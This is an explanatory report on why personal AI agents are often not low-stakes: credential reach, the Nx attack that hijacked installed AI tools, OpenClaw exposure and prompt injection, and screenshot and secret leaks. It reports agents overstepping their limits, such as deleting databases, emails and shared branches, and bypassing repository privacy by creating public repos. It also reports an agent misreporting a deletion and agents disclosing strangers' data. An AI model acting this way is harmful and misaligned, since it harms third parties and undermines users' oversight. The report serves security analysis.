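# When low-stakes assumptions about personal AI agents stop holding

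## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as low-stakes?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many people run one on their own computer or connect one to their own accounts, for private use or for work. Such a personal deployment usually has no security team and nobody else reviewing the agent's work; the user starts the agent and checks on it occasionally. This light supervision relies on a low-stakes assumption, the belief that the agent's errors will be small, affect only its user, be reversible and be noticed in time. When that belief is wrong, the errors can harm third parties, who neither run the agent nor agreed to its use.

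The assumption usually holds well enough. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. These figures are a model's estimates, based on single actions viewed apart from the rest of their sessions, and they cover thousands of customers rather than personal agents specifically. But if the 0.8% is right, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take an irreversible one more than once a day on average, and the percentage doesn't show how bad the worst of those could be.

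### An ordinary coding task

Suppose a freelance developer looks after a small booking site for a client and types "fix the failing tests" into a coding agent. (Tests are short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should.) Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes six steps the agent might take when given that request: it runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. The result of each step goes back to the model, which picks the next one, so the developer doesn't choose any of the steps.

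The agent's access is much wider than the task requires. Anthropic describes it as any command the user could run from the same terminal. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or publish with its access, whether or not the task needs it.

Part of that reach comes from credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a service, and its scope is the set of actions it permits. The booking site has to connect to its database, so a database credential may well be in a settings file in the project folder, where the agent can read it. If a credential is missing, the agent may ask the user for it. In a sample of 500,000 turns that Anthropic examined, requests for credentials, tokens or access made up 12% of the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own. So the agent's reach can grow in the middle of a task, when the user mostly wants it to carry on.

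The project is stored in a repository, which holds its files and the full history of changes to them. GitHub's *About repositories* explains that anyone who clones a repository downloads every version of every file, and that anyone on the internet can access a public repository. A password that the developer removed last year is therefore still in the repository's history.

Once the tests pass, the agent may send its changes to the repository, which can start a pipeline of automated steps that test, build and release the software. GitHub lets a project's owner set these steps to run whenever a particular event occurs, such as a new change or a request to merge one. The last step can put the result into production, the live version that customers use. The pipeline runs whether a person or an agent caused the event, unless someone has set it up to check.

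Finally, the repair may need a newer version of some component. The agent would download it from a package registry, a public store of ready-made software. Developers can also publish their own packages on registries such as npm, which serves the JavaScript language. The components, tools and services that a piece of software depends on form its supply chain. The developer in this example is part of such a chain, using strangers' code and perhaps supplying code to other strangers.

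Nothing has gone wrong so far, but in response to a four-word request, an agent has run code from people the developer has never met, read a file containing a database password, and started a process that ends on a client's live site.

### Four conditions

Treating an AI agent as low-stakes means assuming that each error is small, that it affects only the user, that someone can undo it, and that someone will notice it before it happens again or an outsider exploits it. People treat these four claims as one because they tend to go together, but any of them can fail while the other three hold.

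Size is the easiest condition to picture. In August 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that they had asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for a backup. The agent put the copy in the wrong place, tried to remove it, and instead deleted the developer's whole profile folder. Tom's Hardware reported the story in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, but the account rests on that one post. If it is accurate, the developer lost a lot, but the loss was their own and they knew about it straight away. With a current copy on another disk, they would have lost a day to restoring files, and only the size condition would have failed. Without one, the error was also irreversible.

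An error can also be trivial and still affect other people. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong meeting, one of the nine guests writes back within a minute, and the user reinstates it. Little harm is done, but software that the guests never agreed to has disrupted their afternoon. In coding work, one missing word in a request can determine whether an agent changes only the user's own things or other people's too. Anthropic gives an example, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Anthropic also classes that deletion as irreversible, so two conditions for low stakes failed at once.

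Software makers have worked hardest on letting users undo an agent's actions. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and the user can rewind. According to Anthropic, however, the snapshots cover only file changes and cannot reverse what an agent does to a remote database, another company's service or a live deployment. Users are therefore protected mainly when an agent works on their own files, where mistakes were least likely to hurt anyone else. Even there, a small loss can be permanent. If an agent deletes a page of notes that no snapshot or backup covers, the user can't recover it, even if they notice within seconds and have lost only twenty minutes' work.

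Treating an agent as low-stakes also assumes that someone will notice its mistakes before they add up. A bookkeeping agent that enters a daily expense $2 too high does negligible damage on any one day, and anyone can correct the entry. If nobody notices for a year, the user's accounts are out by $730. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case of an agent repeating a mistake that would have been only a nuisance if made once. An assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw had been instructed only to suggest which emails to delete. When its context (the text a model has in front of it as it works) grew too long, the software compressed it, the instruction was lost, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

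Exploitation is different because an error may do no harm until somebody finds it. A password in a public repository is harmless until a stranger reads it, and the owner can replace it in a minute. The key factor is the detection lag, the time between a harmful event and its discovery by someone who can respond.

There is little evidence that users reliably notice harmful actions, though they may feel surest of this because many agents ask permission before they act. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests. It also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own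 projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result as an argument for replacing the requests with an automatic check. Even so, users would have to be much more careful than the testers for permission requests to be a reliable safeguard.

Experienced users still supervise agents, but less by approving actions beforehand and more by interrupting. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. But an interruption comes after the agent has started, so it helps much more with a long task that is going wrong than with a single command that finishes in a second.

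A single measure of severity can combine the size, reach and permanence of harm, and for some purposes that works. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A 0 was a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Size, reach and permanence all increase together along that scale. When deciding what to do about a particular agent, it seems better to consider them separately because they need different remedies. For example, a backup doesn't help when a secret has leaked, nor does a faster alarm once a deletion is complete.

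### Christiano's definition

The phrase "low stakes" has a more exact meaning in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In his 2021 essay "Low-stakes alignment", the researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the average behavior of the system matters, over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

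He also gave a formal version. Suppose an AI system makes T decisions in a row. Take any one of them and compare two possible outputs, assuming that the system behaves well at every later step. The two will differ in how good the future is expected to be. The symbol ρ (the Greek letter rho) stands for an upper limit on that difference, so ρ is the most that one decision can matter. The symbol k stands for the delay before correction: by the time the system makes decision number t + k, its developers can have trained it on everything up to decision t. The goal is then for the system's total result to fall short of a well-aligned system's by no more than

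O(ρk√T)

where the O means "at most some fixed multiple of this, once T is large".

The square root is attractive because the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks toward zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million raises √T from 100 to 1,000, so a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total shortfall. If a system kept making the same mistakes forever, its losses would grow in proportion to T. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for some simple learning problems, but not for neural networks, where Christiano argued only informally that something similar should hold.

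The factor ρk is the damage the system can do before correction takes effect. If ρk is small compared with everything there is to lose, the formula guarantees that losses during learning are limited and that their average over time keeps falling. If ρk is about as large as everything there is to lose, all of it could be lost in the first week and the formula would still hold, but a good average afterward would not make up for the loss.

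In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that a total shortfall that grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions, is an acceptable goal only if catastrophe is impossible. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Instead of adding up shortfalls, they multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each decision to get the chance of avoiding it over the whole period. An agent that is 99.99% safe on each of 200 decisions a day has about a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 30 days. They also prove that, in the worst case, an agent that consults a human mentor more and more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's behavior follows a pattern the agent can learn.

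Christiano assumed low stakes because he wanted to separate the problem of finding a good objective to train AI systems on from the problem of preventing rare disasters. He was not describing personal agents, and he did not claim that the world is low-stakes. He thought even a low-stakes world could go badly if many small changes added up to something that nobody understood.

His measure also has no symbol for who bears the loss. It is a single total, in which a dollar lost by a stranger counts the same as a dollar lost by the user. Of the other three conditions, size corresponds to ρ and noticing roughly to k, although for a personal agent "correction" usually means that the user restores a file or changes a setting, rather than retraining. Reversibility is part of ρ, because the comparison assumes good behavior afterward, so a mistake that the system can later repair counts as a smaller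 loss than one it cannot.

ρ and k still depend on the situation as well as on the model, so the same system can be low-stakes one day and not the next.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a day, each of which can cost at most $5, and the user reviews the work and corrects errors every evening. The user can lose at most 200 × $5, or $1,000, in a day. In Christiano's terms, this maximum loss is ρk, where ρ is $5 and k is 200 decisions. Many people would reasonably run such an agent without hesitation.

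Now the user saves another credential in the project folder, and this one allows the agent to delete a customer database worth $200,000. A single decision can now cost 200 times the old daily limit. The model and the task haven't changed, but the product ρk has risen to $40 million, far more than there is to lose, since the same database can't be deleted 200 times. The formula is still correct, but it no longer rules out any possible loss. Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) reports a similar real case from April 2026, when an agent wiped three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds.

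More frequent reviews would not protect the user from the larger loss. If the agent works around the clock and someone checks it every hour instead of every evening, the old limit of $1,000 drops to about $42, but the $200,000 does not change. It falls only if the credential no longer allows deletion, or if a copy of the database exists somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Experience would also give the user little warning. Suppose the agent deletes the database by mistake once in every million decisions. At 73,000 decisions a year, the chance of a deletion in any one year is about 7%. The average cost is $14,600 a year, but in roughly 93 years out of 100 the user would see a spotless record, as if the credential had never been there. A few hundred good sessions therefore reveal little about this sort of risk, though users may naturally respond to them by approving more and more actions automatically.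 Customers would bear part of the $200,000 loss, and they have no record to look at.

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether real agents do the same job harmlessly in one setting and destructively in another. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline replications, nearly all with a matching control that kept the task but removed the hazard reported as the cause. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1% of runs without it.

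One of these replications, which closely resembles the booking site case, recreates a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. A user asks the agent to fix a broken search function, and a coding agent would ordinarily start by running the project's tests. In one version, the tests share a database with the live site, so running them wipes 1,206 records. Agents ran them in about half of the runs. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, all 15 runs left the records intact.

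The percentages don't show how often agents do harm in everyday use, because Wang and colleagues started from incidents that had already gone wrong and placed each hazard where an agent would encounter it during normal work. In 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models repeated the harm during the main runs. On the 63 replications it could complete, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. A better model therefore reduces the chance of harm, but removing the hazard reduces it much more.

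Of the 199 incidents in the catalog, 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration. In 62 of those 72, nobody was attacking the agent. It was doing what its user had asked when it encountered something ordinary, such as a shared database or a very long inbox.

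## What can an agent reach from a developer's machine?

An agent on a personal computer can usually reach whatever its user can, because desktop operating systems run each program under the account of the person who started it. When a program asks to open a file, the system checks whether the account has permission. For most files, it doesn't check whether the program has a reason to open them. This works well enough for a text editor, which does roughly the same things every day. A coding agent runs under the same account, but its next step is much harder to predict.

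An agent can also use most of the user's accounts, because the user has already logged in to them. A command-line tool for GitHub or a cloud provider saves a token after the first login, and any program that later runs the tool uses that login. Keys for other services are stored in settings files or in environment variables, which are named values that a terminal passes to every program it starts, so an agent may have some keys before it opens any files. A browser keeps the user logged in to sites, so an agent that controls the browser can get into the user's webmail without a password or a code from their phone. If the user links the agent to a messaging account, it can write to people under the user's name.

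Fixing the tests on the booking site takes far less access than this. The agent needs one project folder, the command that runs the tests, and a temporary database. It doesn't need the developer's email, the keys to their cloud account, or the folders of three other clients. But the instruction "fix the failing tests" describes the task without restricting what the agent can open. The extra access does no harm as long as the agent interprets the request correctly and nobody else steers it.

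An agent can also start with almost no access. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of running OpenClaw. On a personal machine, the agent has access by default to all local files, credentials and services. On a separate rented machine, the user can add services one at a time through OAuth grants, which are standing permissions that let one application act on a user's account with another service. A grant can, for example, let the agent read a calendar but not change it. The second arrangement takes more work, and an agent that can't see the user's files is less useful.

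### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, attackers exploited this inherited access by running AI tools that developers had already installed. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with about 6 million installs a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, the attackers stole the team's npm publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx on August 26, which stayed available for four hours. Installing one ran a script that searched the computer for credentials and used the victim's own GitHub login to upload the results to a new public repository.

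GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of those repositories. About half still worked when it checked.

The script also looked for three AI tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q), started any it found with permission requests switched off, and told them to list files that might contain secrets. GitGuardian found that the tools produced the list on only 95 of the 366 systems where the script tried to use them. The security company Wiz also examined the leaked files, and its *s1ngularity's Aftermath* puts the success rate at under a quarter. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and a default setting that confines Gemini to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

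In the 20,000 files that the attackers took this way, Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 from the whole attack, so the theft would have been nearly as large if no victim had owned an AI tool. Still, the attackers searched each computer without having to write the search code themselves, and the tools ran on the victims' subscriptions with the victims' access.

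The harm soon reached employers. On August 28 the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organizations, and more than 6,700 repositories. One organization had over 700 repositories published. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories containing 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 still worked, about ten times as many as it had found working in the first wave. In a third wave, starting on August 31, the attackers used two compromised accounts to publish another 500 repositories from a single organization.

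Wiz contacted more than 50 badly affected organizations, and the vast majority said they hadn't heard of the attack before. The evidence was often in individual users' repositories, which their employers' logs didn't cover. A developer who thought their computer concerned only them had put their employer's source code at risk by installing an update.

### Secrets on compromised machines

On November 24, 2025, the second version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, copied credentials from infected machines and published them on GitHub, which gave researchers an unusually detailed record of the secrets those machines held. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, which appeared 294,842 times in total. In its first analysis, days after the attack, 3,760 of the distinct secrets still worked. More probably worked when they were stolen,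 because some owners had already replaced theirs.

Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, on average. The Hacker News (2026) lists settings files, command history, code editor settings, cached tokens and leftover build files. A developer who removes a key from one file may therefore leave seven copies that an agent, or anything else running under their account, can read.

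GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of machines held more than 10 secrets and 405 machines held more than 100. These counts must include duplicates or keys that several machines shared, because 405 machines with more than 100 secrets each would hold over 40,500 in total, and the whole dataset has only 33,185 distinct secrets.

Of the machines in GitGuardian's data, 59% were pipeline servers and roughly 2,800 were personal, though GitGuardian presents the data as showing how many secrets a typical developer's workstation holds. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports an even smaller personal share in another analysis, where 23% of the files came from developers' machines. All the machines in GitGuardian's data had also run a malicious package, so they weren't a random sample of developers' computers.

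An agent on a laptop can't directly read the files on a pipeline server, so the totals overstate what a personal agent would find. But they show that working keys are common in ordinary files, often in several copies, and that many of the computers involved are the kind people now run agents on.

### OpenClaw

In early 2026 OpenClaw, the software behind the assistant that deleted more than 200 emails, brought this kind of access to many more people. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created it as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw a few days later. Users send it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a program on the host machine, called the gateway, that gathers the chat history and the permitted tools and passes them to a language model. The agent can then run other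 programs on that machine. By default it also runs every 30 minutes to go through a list of standing instructions, whether or not the user is there.

Each service the user connects adds to the agent's reach. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, lists email, GitHub, Slack, web browsers and smart-home devices among the services a user can connect. Someone who takes over the gateway can use all the connected services. If a work mailbox is connected, the intruder can read colleagues' messages and send new ones in the user's name. They can also copy or change the code in any connected employer's repository.

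The agent may also use accounts its user didn't have in mind. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) quotes a user who connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. This is one person's report, but an agent with access to a browser where Instagram was already open wouldn't have needed a separate connection. Access control failures were the largest category of weakness in the study, making up 35.3% of those it classified.

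### Exposed control pages

OpenClaw's control page accepts connections only from the same machine by default. Many users wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they installed it on a rented server and opened the page to the internet. According to Cruz, users got around the default block in two ways. Some changed a setting to turn off the check on which device was connecting. Others put a relay in front of the gateway, which made every visitor appear to be on the same machine and could remove the need for a password. When the software did require a password, it accepted the single letter "a" as one.

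Published counts of exposed installations range from about 21,000 to 500,000. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and Cruz report their own companies' scans. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the first total from the security company SecurityScorecard, and The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a much larger one. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates SecurityScorecard's report to February 9. For late March, a small security blog gives a count in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, gives a second-hand figure.

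| Date (2026) | Counted by | Method | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | Search for control pages titled with either of the two earlier names | 21,639 |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Daily scans of the default port, adding up every distinct installation seen | Over 30,000 |
| Reported February 9 | SecurityScorecard | Scan that recognizes the software from its responses | 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses |
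| February | SecurityScorecard | Later reading of the company's rising count | Over 135,000 |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | Search of Censys data for live OpenClaw installations on four ports | 63,070 |
| Late March | Unnamed, cited in *ASTELD* | "Live checks" | About 500,000 |

Some of the variation comes from the methods. Cruz's total includes installations that had gone offline by the end of the fortnight, and Censys's search would have missed any page that already carried the OpenClaw name. The 500,000 figure deserves little weight because it is about eight times CyberDesserts' count from around the same time and the term "live checks" is very vague.

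The trend is uncertain too. CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February, but it was comparing SecurityScorecard's scan with Censys's. Of the two counts based on Censys data, the one from March was nearly three times the one from January, though they used different searches. Exposure could have risen steeply in February and then fallen, but we can't tell from these counts by how much.

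"Exposed" also covers very different levels of danger. Most of the pages that Censys found still required a token before showing anything. In March, about half of these installations were on servers rented from three Chinese cloud companies, not on personal computers. A rented server probably doesn't hold family photographs or a browser full of logins, but it holds the keys to whatever services the user has connected. CyberDesserts also found databases running on thousands of the same servers.

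MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization, investigated four OpenClaw incidents for ATLAS, its catalog of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2026) reports that on January 25 a security researcher found hundreds of control pages on the public internet. They obtained credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. They then typed requests into the chat and used the agent's own abilities to gain full control of the container, the closed-off environment where the agent was running.

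Keeping the control page private wasn't enough either. In the February 1 case, researchers showed that clicking a malicious link could let an attacker reach a gateway on the user's machine, change the agent's settings and run commands outside its closed-off environment. In the February 3 case, researchers used prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and follow it as an instruction. They hid the text in a web page, and the agent ran a script that planted lasting instructions for its later sessions. The remaining case involved a malicious add-on.

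Researchers carried out all four, so the cases show what was possible and don't measure how much anyone stole. MITRE rated most of the techniques as demonstrated, and only a few as already used in real attacks. Its main criticism was that a single agent could read files, use credentials and send data over the network, with no boundary or approval step between those actions.

### Stolen configuration files

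Password-stealing malware copies files from a computer it has already infected, so it doesn't need an exposed page or a prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, reports that several families of this malware were quickly adapted to target the places where OpenClaw stored credentials. OpenClaw kept API keys (which let one program use another's services), OAuth tokens and past conversations in plain text.

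Malware has long stolen passwords saved in browsers. An agent's files may be more useful to a thief, because they can contain both keys to several services and conversations that explain what each service is for. Some of the keys may also keep working after the owner removes the malware, unless the owner cancels them. If one of the keys opens a shared work account, the theft also exposes colleagues who have never used the machine.

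OpenClaw's developers have fixed many weaknesses since then. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, a number that partly reflects how many people had started looking. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that a later review by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and that the developers fixed all the actionable ones. Permissions repeatedly failed to carry through correctly when a request took several steps, so a limit set at the beginning might not apply by the end.

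The plain-text problem has lasted longer. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a local store for secrets but didn't encrypt it on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Encryption would help if someone copied the disk, but it would help less against malware running under the user's account, since the agent has to unlock the secrets to use them and the malware may be able to do the same.

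### Disclosure to people who only asked

In *Agents of Chaos*, strangers got private information from agents by talking to them. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to Discord and its own isolated machine, on which it could run any command. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, usually without being the agent's owner, the person who had set it up and controlled it. The study looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

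In one test, a researcher told an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders' addresses and subject lines, mostly from messages that had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher asked for the text, Ash supplied nine unrelated emails in full.

In another test, the team filled a mailbox with invented personal details and put an agent called Jarvis in charge of it. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for a Social Security number contained in one of the emails. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it, including the Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. The refusal apparently depended on the wording of the request, since both requests would have revealed the Social Security number.

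The agents refused some requests. Two refused to hand over their configuration files, although they carried out most other requests from strangers. One refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

Strangers could also cause damage. A researcher sent Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret and later pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it erased its own email setup after the researcher twice approved a reset. It then reported that the secret had been deleted, but the owner found the original email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to set up Ash's email again by hand.

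The researchers had deliberately given the agents broad powers, and a more restrictive setup would have prevented some of these failures. But any agent that answers email needs to read the mailbox, which is full of messages from other people and information about them. When the researcher asked Jarvis to check whether it had missed anything, it returned 18 conversations, including one that contained a personal secret about someone other than the owner.

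## How do agents publish what was meant to stay private?

In *Agents of Chaos*, strangers got other people's emails by asking Ash and Jarvis for them. An agent can also put private material on the public internet while carrying out an ordinary request from its own user, and then anyone can read it without asking. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report on such cases by the security company Glow, counts more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories, from developers at more than 300 organizations. Glow doesn't name the organizations, but it says they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

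### Screenshots for reviewers

Each case Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to show that a visual change had worked. Suppose the developer of the booking site asks an agent to stop the calendar from covering the menu, and to include before and after screenshots for a colleague who checks every change. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. The repository is private, so only people working on the site can see the request.

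A person would drag the two images into the pull request in a web browser, and GitHub would store them. But coding agents usually work from the command line. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not images. The agents in Glow's cases put the images somewhere public, typically in a new repository they created for the purpose, and linked to them from the private pull request. They could instead have told the developer that they had the screenshots but couldn't attach them. Reviewers saw the images in the pull request as expected, but anyone else who found the public repository could see them too.

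Glow reproduced the behavior in a laboratory with Claude Code, using the model Claude Opus 5. The project was a version of the game Minesweeper in a private repository, and the task was to change the color of the header and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and that GitHub would therefore show reviewers a broken image in place of any picture stored there. It was also trying to keep everything except a single web page out of the project. It decided that the only way to satisfy both requirements was to "host the PNGs elsewhere, so I created a new public repo". (PNG is an image format.)

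The agent had recognized that the project was private, but it treated this as a technical obstacle to displaying an image. A human colleague would probably have taken it as a sign that strangers weren't supposed to see the work. Glow considers the reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organizations, but Glow describes a single laboratory run, which can't show how often an agent would respond to the same request this way. The request didn't mention publishing, so a developer who read it beforehand would have had little reason to add a rule about public repositories.

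At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository under the developer's GitHub username and uploaded screenshots showing a third-party utility company's billing records. The images were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

The manufacturer's security team had missed the images because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and the images were outside the company's own area of GitHub. In 93% of cases, Glow found images in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. A company that checks only its own repositories won't see these images, and if the employee leaves, they stay in an account the company has even less reason to check. Programs that scan for leaked passwords are little help because they read text, not images. The developer was unlikely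 to notice either, since the pull request contained exactly the comparison they had asked for.

Agents sometimes used an existing tool for the workaround. At about a third of the affected organizations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says that at several large organizations the agent found the tool and used it to get around the restriction. Elsewhere, developers may have chosen gitshot themselves, in which case the agent was following an existing bad habit. More than 100 accounts leaked internal work this way. One belonged to someone at a financial services firm, and its images showed the firm's console for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

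At one software vendor, the workaround became standard practice. Agents working for several engineers started publishing review screenshots in early July 2026. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, which is written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. They then uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. That vendor accounts for roughly one in thirteen of the images Glow found.

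The first agent was trying to solve a problem, but later agents only had to follow the saved instructions, so nothing prompted them to consider whether a public repository was a good idea. A saved skill can also outlast the problem it solved. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026) reports that GitHub's command-line program can now attach images, but an agent with the old skill may keep publishing screenshots until someone edits the instructions.

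The counts come from Glow, which sells security products. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026), a press report, repeats them without adding an independent count. There is no figure for how many screenshots agents shared safely over the same period, so the 13,000 images show that the practice was widespread but not how likely any one request was to cause a leak.

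Glow advises affected companies to delete the images everywhere, ask anyone who has a copy to do the same, and replace any credentials that are readable in them. Changing a password makes the leaked one useless. But a utility company can't replace its billing history, and a rival who has seen an unreleased feature will still know about it after the images are deleted.

An agent can publish private material even when nothing obstructs it. Olejnik, in *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, describes an incident on ClawdINT, an open platform where AI agents research current events and publish their assessments. About a week after the platform opened, an OpenClaw agent posted a well-structured assessment that correctly credited its source, an internal threat intelligence system at a cybersecurity firm, to which the agent apparently also had access. The agent did well by the standards of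 the task, since it found relevant material and cited it. But it had one tool for reading confidential reports and another for publishing, and it seems to have used the confidential material as it would have used a news article.

### Saved approvals

Agents chose to publish the screenshots, but credentials have leaked because a coding tool kept a record of what its user had approved. In November 2026 the software security company Apiiro reported 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories, all connected with Claude Code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes in detail how they got there.

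Suppose the booking site's developer asks the agent how many customers booked yesterday. The agent writes a command that connects to the client's database, and it copies the password into the command because the database requires one. Claude Code then prompts the developer for permission to run the command. The developer expects to ask the same question tomorrow, so they choose "Yes, and don't ask again".

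To recognize the command next time, Claude Code stores a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. Sometimes the rule is a general pattern, such as any command that starts the project's tests. At other times it is the exact command, including the password, which is then saved as plain text. The developer who approved the command isn't told that this made a new copy of the client's password.

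At this point the copy is still only on the developer's computer. It becomes public if someone commits the file, recording it in the repository's history, and the repository is or later becomes public. To try to prevent this, Claude Code adds the file's name, when it first creates the file, to a list of files that Git, the program that manages repositories, ignores on that computer. But the list is part of one user's settings and isn't copied with the project, so it doesn't protect someone who copies the folder to another machine. It also has no effect on a file that is already in the repository.

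Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the settings file on public GitHub. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained secrets, 1,379 different ones in all. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 in old versions of repositories, in a second settings file that teams share, and in saved conversations with agents, which brings Apiiro's total to 2,539.

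The 1.1% is an average over people who had barely used the feature and people who had relied on it for months. Every approval can add a line to the file, so it grows with use. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes held a secret, compared with one in ten files over 8 kilobytes. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, found 37 credentials in one such file during a routine cleanup. Users approve nearly all requests anyway, and it is natural for a busy user to avoid being asked the same question again. The most experienced users may therefore have the most secrets to leak.

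People who know about security can still make this mistake. A security professional who writes ironPeak had been approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later discovered that they had committed a file containing database passwords and API keys to a repository.

Many of the secrets protected other people's information, and more than a third of all the secrets gave direct access to a database. Apiiro traced files to 63 organizations. Its most serious finds included an administrator's cloud key belonging to a database company and the owner's password for a database of medical records. Patients whose records are in that database have no way of knowing that someone asked a coding agent to run a query, or which button that person pressed afterward.

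The extent of any harm is unknown. Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked or report whether anyone had used them. One company it contacted confirmed that its key had been live. Some of the other secrets had probably expired, and some may have belonged to empty test systems.

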